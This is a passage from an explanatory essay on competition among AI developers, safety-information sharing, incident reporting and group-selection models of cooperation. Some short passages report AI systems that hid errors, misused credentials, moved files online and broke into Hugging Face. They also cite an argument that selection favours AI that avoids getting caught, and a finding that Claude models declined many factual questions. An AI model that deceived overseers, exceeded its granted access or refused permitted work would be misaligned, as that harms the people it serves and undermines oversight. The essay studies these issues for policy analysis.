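Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a partial version of the effect. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of it this way and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs did not react, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For productivity improvements of up to 100 percent, the labs' response cancels between 26 and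 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The starting risk is an assumption, so the size of these numbers means little. The useful result is that labs keep most, but not all, of the gain in safety.

Publishing findings about capabilities has a different effect in Gan's model. If every lab published such findings at once, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. The risk would fall to about 6 percent, the same as under a common limit on research. This is closer to leveling than to making safety easier, because it evens out the labs' chances of winning, although the winner still gets the whole prize. But it works only if publication is immediate and complete. A lab that delayed publishing or kept some research private would regain its head start, and foreign competitors could use whatever the others published.

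Companies can use cheaper computing power to improve either safety or performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that lowering its price can make developers safer when more computing power improves safety faster than performance. Under many of the conditions the paper examines, subsidizing the less careful developer is better, because the careful one will not compromise as much on safety to compete.

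All of these models assume that companies weigh safety against its cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that developers do not necessarily choose safety measures this way. A company that ignores a measure because nobody on its staff is responsible for it may keep ignoring it even after a competitor has made it cheap.

### What companies have shared

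Most organized sharing takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up in July 2023. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The agreement covers jailbreaks and other model weaknesses, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum had already helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks and malicious users.

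The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists what members had shared in the first year, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security.

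In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with their own internal safety tests and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, which avoided errors but left many questions unanswered. The companies shared findings about products that anyone with access could have tested, but they did not share their training methods.

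Competitors can also cooperate out of commercial interest. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect distillation in April 2026. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. The companies wanted to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models this way. Each company protects its own product by taking part, so the sharing is reciprocal rather than altruistic.

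Incident reporting is less developed. The Forum distinguishes it from sharing because a report usually goes one way, from a company to a public authority, after a specific event. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Kanchwala describes unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (*OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

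These disclosures cover a small part of the incidents. Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* cited an Axios report that the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases, many of them not public. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Because labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, even a low failure rate produces many incidents.

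The research organization GovAI concludes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies across the industry learn from AI incidents. It examines the case in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

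The White House accord of September 29, 2026, does little to increase the sharing of safety results. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. According to Gan, the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to make audit results public. On sharing, the companies agreed only to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does include xAI, which the Forum did not name among its participants in May.

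### Reasons to hold back

Paying for safety research and giving away the results can cost a company more than it gains. Suppose a study costs 3 units and would save each of three companies 2. No company would pay for it alone, although it would save the three 6 units in total. If the study cost 1.5 units, any company would gain by paying for it alone, but each would prefer that a competitor do it and share the results. A promise to share results does not solve either problem, but an agreement to split the cost does. For the 3-unit study, each company would pay 1 unit and save 2.

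Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar problem in the race itself when the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster. Suppose that both teams' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.8, and nobody knows anyone's capability. Half of the benefit of a team's safety then comes from making its own system safer, which it values fully. The other half comes from making its rival's victory safer, which it values only a fifth as much. The team therefore chooses 60 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered.

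Companies also worry about losing trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, legal liability or punishment by regulators. Its legal and technical arrangements are meant to protect intellectual property. The Forum also advises against requiring companies to report a problem to the government once they have told a competitor about it, since they would then tell competitors less. This is a reasonable concern, but the Forum's own members would have to do the reporting.

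Some safety results also make models more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them less likely to give harmful replies and more useful to customers. The Forum's limits on use are hard to enforce for such results, because researchers who have learned a method cannot avoid drawing on it in other work. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A shared result that helps it catch up could therefore lead it to take the risk.

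Competition law limits what companies can agree on. A joint warning about a jailbreak is unlikely to worry a regulator, but an agreement to delay new models could reduce competition. Gan notes that U.S. law treats qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason, so courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition instead of banning them automatically. He suggests distinguishing safety standards and limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. He does not claim to show that an exemption would be harmless, and he notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

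### Whether sharing has changed behavior

The main evidence that sharing has changed what companies do comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member firms. It has also used shared information to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that could help with biological or cyber attacks. But it gives no examples of companies changing a model, and it does not say how much safer any model became. The Forum and its members also have an interest in showing that voluntary sharing works.

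Companies have responded to their own incidents. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI said in September that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards. GovAI writes that voluntary investigations of some of the year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but their limited scope left important questions open. Neither case shows a company changing its practice because of something a competitor told it.

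Jailbreaks would allow a direct test of sharing. If a company found a set of jailbreaks that work on its competitors' models, it could share a randomly chosen half of them. If the shared ones stopped working much sooner than the others, sharing would have made those models safer. Researchers would also have to check whether the companies then released more capable models sooner, which could offset part of the gain. The Forum already has secure channels for sharing the jailbreaks, but withholding the rest would leave competitors exposed, so the company would have to share them soon afterward.

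## What group competition would mean among AI developers

In Bowles's models, sharing slows the decline of altruists inside each band, but altruists spread because bands with many of them take land from other bands. Proposals to share windfalls or safety results among AI developers include the sharing but not the rival bands. If the developers are like the members of a band, then for sharing to spread in the same way, something else has to make groups of developers that share do better than groups that don't.

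Nobody seems to have applied reproductive leveling to AI developers in print, so the comparison below is untested. A few authors have applied selection between groups to AI, but the groups they consider are made up of AI systems, users or employees.

### Selection among AI systems, users and employees

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they differ, each generation resembles the last, and some kinds spread faster than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that developers already build new models on their most successful ones, and that rivals imitate those. Hendrycks expects competition to favor selfish systems because, for example, an AI agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught breaking it.

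Selection between groups does not reassure him. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops without mercy, and he thinks AI systems would be more likely to treat one another as their group than to include people in it. He adds that a group holds together only if it does better than some of its members could by leaving.

One weakness in his argument is that developers choose which models to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and breeders often prefer docile animals. AI systems would then become selfish mainly if competition pushed developers to choose harmful models.

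Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model people who use AI for creative work. Some let it produce most of the work, while others ask it only for suggestions. In their main example, letting AI produce most of the work halves people's average error when they learn from the most skilled person, but also halves the variety of results. Asking only for suggestions reduces error by 20 percent and variety by 5 percent. Groups that hand over most of the work are ahead at first, but the other groups overtake them after 18 generations because progress depends on rare, unusually good results.

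Within a mixed population, handing over the work still wins, because each person benefits more from it. Asking for suggestions can win through competition between groups, but only if group boundaries are strong. AI companies have weak boundaries, since researchers change employers and companies copy each other's products.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's equation to companies that employ both people and AI agents. It separates selection among the people, selection among the agents, and the effects of each on the other. Because the groups in this model are companies, the equation can describe how a company's internal rules spread, but not whether companies gain by sharing with competitors.

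### How well the parts match

| Part of the models | Foragers | AI developers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person who is an altruist for life or never | A company that can change its policy | Partial |
| Group | A band | An industry, an alliance or a country's developers | Depends on who the rivals are |
| Payoff and fitness | Food, then surviving children | Profit, then investment and market share | Partial |
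| Copying | Children inherit altruism and newcomers learn rules | Companies imitate successful models and methods | Good for methods, poor for willingness to bear costs |
| Variation between groups | Median F_ST of 0.076 | No known equivalent | Unknown |
| Contests | The winner takes the loser's land | A race, a lost market or a war | Partial |
| Enforcement | Ridicule and exclusion | Contracts, exclusion and law | Weak without law |

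Companies can change their behavior. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an opponent's previous choice predicted a participant's choice far better than the participant's own previous choice did. If companies respond to each other in the same way, sharing could change their behavior within months instead of slowly changing which companies survive.

A line of models could also count as the individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that all running copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so one flaw can affect them all. Companies that adopt the same safety method have a similar problem. Suppose five companies use different methods, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 41 percent, and the chance that all fail is 1 in 100,000.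 If the companies share one of these methods, both chances are 10 percent. Sharing is safer if a single failure could cause a global disaster, but more dangerous if all five would have to fail to cause one.

There are no figures for the variation between groups of AI developers, and it isn't clear that they would mean much. If two countries had five developers each, with three careful ones in the first country and one in the second, F_ST would be 0.17. If one more company in the second country became careful, F_ST would fall to 0.04. Randomly dividing ten companies, some careful and some not, into two groups of five would produce an average F_ST of 0.11, which is above the forager median. With so few companies, one board's decision can therefore affect F_ST more than any lasting difference between the groups.

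There are also too few contests among AI developers for group selection to work reliably. Bowles's models cover many bands over thousands of generations, so a small advantage has time to take effect. Two countries may race to build advanced AI only once. Even a country whose rules gave it a three in four chance of winning could lose, and its rules might disappear with it.

Enforcement depends on how unequal the developers are. Hendrycks bases what he calls an AI Leviathan on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. It is a coalition of AI systems that stops any one of them from seizing power, and he warns that it would be useless if one system were stronger than all the others combined. The same limit applies to companies. Three developers with 25, 20 and 15 percent of the world's computing power might together restrain one with 40 percent, but not if it had 60 percent and they shared the rest.

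### One worldwide group

If every developer in the world joined one sharing agreement, there would be no rival group, so the between-group term in Price's equation would be zero. Even complete pooling could then only keep careful companies from declining relative to less careful ones.

A drought can serve as a contest between bands because some survive it and others don't. An AI disaster that struck everyone could not, because no group with better rules would survive to spread them.

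People can still act on a danger they foresee, and Hendrycks urges companies and nations to "engage in unprecedented multi-lateral cooperation to extinguish competitive pressures." This is almost the opposite of Bowles's mechanism, in which competition between groups favors cooperation within them. Without that competition, cooperation would have to rest on something else, such as law.

Law could restrain AI developers even if none of them were altruists. In Tan's model of two players racing to release an AI, each counts only its own loss from a disaster, which is half the total. With ten equally exposed players, each would count a tenth. Liability or regulation could lead each to act as if it bore the full loss. Hendrycks's example is aviation, where U.S. officials must approve an aircraft's design before it enters service, and deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in 20 years.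 He adds that regulators learned many aviation rules from crashes, whereas AI rules need to be in place before a disaster.

For cooperation between countries, Tan points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and credits cooperation on nuclear proliferation with stopping several countries from building bombs. Such treaties need ways to detect cheating. Tan expects that checking each other's research would slow the race during development but could make its final stage less stable, when one side might break out and finish first. He proposes sharing the prize to reduce the temptation to do so.

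### Pledges to stop competing

A company can also promise to stop competing. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

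The race model used for the windfall clause shows why such a promise could help. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can be fully safe if the rival withdraws for good. That raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the rival's from 0.05 to 0.2. But once the leader has slowed down, the rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8 and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader can therefore slow down without risking being overtaken only if it is sure that the rival will keep its promise.

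The Charter's condition also leaves OpenAI to judge which projects are safety-conscious. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as each justifying their company's part in the race by saying it is more competent at safety. A company that believes this about itself will rarely decide that a rival deserves its help. Slowing down together, as Amodei has called for, would let developers avoid choosing a winner, but many companies would have to agree.

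### Rival blocs

A developer's promise to help a trusted project is least likely to cover a project in a hostile country. If developers in each of two blocs shared windfalls and safety results among themselves while racing against the other bloc, they would most closely resemble foragers in rival bands. This could also be the most dangerous arrangement.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, model how generosity within groups and hostility between them can evolve together. Each person in the model is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant or parochial (hostile to outsiders). Altruists give up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a benefit that their group shares equally. Only tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, and only parochial altruists fight.

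In each generation, every group meets another. The chance that they meet peacefully is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If both groups are nine-tenths tolerant, the meeting is hostile 19 percent of the time, and if both are half tolerant, 75 percent of the time. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If fighters make up 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, the chance of war is 30 percent. War kills 14 percent of the fighters on each side. If the stronger group wins, it also kills 75 percent of the losing group's survivors, and the winners' children replace the dead.

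Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone in the simulations. Together they could, and the population spent most of its time in one of two states:

| | Warlike state | Peaceful state |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruists | Two thirds of people | 4% |
| Hostile meetings between groups | Three quarters | 24% |

The population could switch from one state to the other in less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6 percent of people per generation, less than a third of the estimate from archaeology and ethnography, so the result does not depend on an implausibly high death rate from war.

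Choi and Bowles do not claim that genes for these traits exist. They also write that drawing conclusions about behavior today would require adding learning to the model, because teaching and experience can redirect or override parochialism. The model is therefore not evidence about AI companies, but it shows one way outside hostility could support sharing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did something similar on a small scale when they began sharing ways to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

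Bowles recounts that about 500 sovereign bodies governed Europe seven centuries ago and fewer than 30 were left by the First World War. The national states that survived could tax, borrow and recruit willing soldiers, and many came to limit what the strong could take from the weak. Nine European countries gave all men the vote during or soon after that war. Competition between governments might likewise lead them to make their AI companies share. But Europe's states developed such rules over centuries of war, and an AI race could end in a disaster that leaves no winner.

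Whether blocs make the race safer depends on how much enmity they create. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when the highest possible capability is 0.4 and all capabilities are known, four separate teams with an enmity of 0.5 face an average disaster risk of 84 percent. If they form two blocs that each act as one team, and enmity and the range of capabilities stay the same, the risk falls to 73 percent. But if forming blocs raises enmity to 1, the risk is 87 percent. The blocs are safer than the separate teams only if enmity stays below about 0.83.

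Choi and Bowles find that evenly matched groups tend to avoid war, but in the AI race model a close match is more dangerous, because the leader has less room to be careful. With an enmity of 0.8, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the winner's safety from 0.25 to 0.06.

Tan explains why a deterrent like the one between nuclear powers may not restrain the blocs. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. Suppose a strike carries a fixed loss of 10, an 80 percent chance of success and a further loss of 100 if it fails. Striking is then worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 37.5, or 62.5 if the loss from failure doubles. In Tan's winner-takes-all AI race, where waiting offers no such safety, a bloc with the same numbers would release once the prize reached 12.5, however large the loss from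 failure. He calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region" because a bloc that releases there expects a net loss.

### Competition by reputation

Groups can also compete for customers, investors and talented staff. Bowles hopes that countries will increasingly compete with and copy one another, economically and culturally, instead of going to war. Among AI developers, an alliance with better rules could grow because customers trust it, and other alliances could copy its rules.

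Suppose five companies share a safety seal that earns each of them 3 extra units, and honest testing costs each of them 1. Honest members gain 2, while a member that skips the tests gains 3, so it does better than its partners, as a non-altruist does in a band. Pooling half of these gains would halve its advantage, but customers would still stop trusting the seal if enough members cheated. Expelling cheats works better here. If a member that skips the tests loses the seal whenever auditors catch it, honest testing is more profitable as long as they catch more than one cheat in three.

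In Harré's model, a set of rules spreads among companies if it improves the work of people and AI agents by more than it costs to monitor and enforce. His example of a failed rule is an Amazon scheduling algorithm that gave workers consecutive shifts less than eight hours apart. Absences and accidents increased, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system without being taken over by a competitor. However, the harm fell on Amazon's own workers, who could put pressure on the company.

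Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people who are not its customers. Customers notice when a model gives wrong answers, but few can tell whether it would help someone else build a weapon. Hendrycks also notes that a product can spread because it only appears useful, and one that only appears safe could spread in the same way. Competition by reputation is therefore most likely to reward safety that buyers can observe for themselves. Other kinds of safety would require outside auditors or regulators to test the systems and publish the results, or to exclude unsafe ones from the market.
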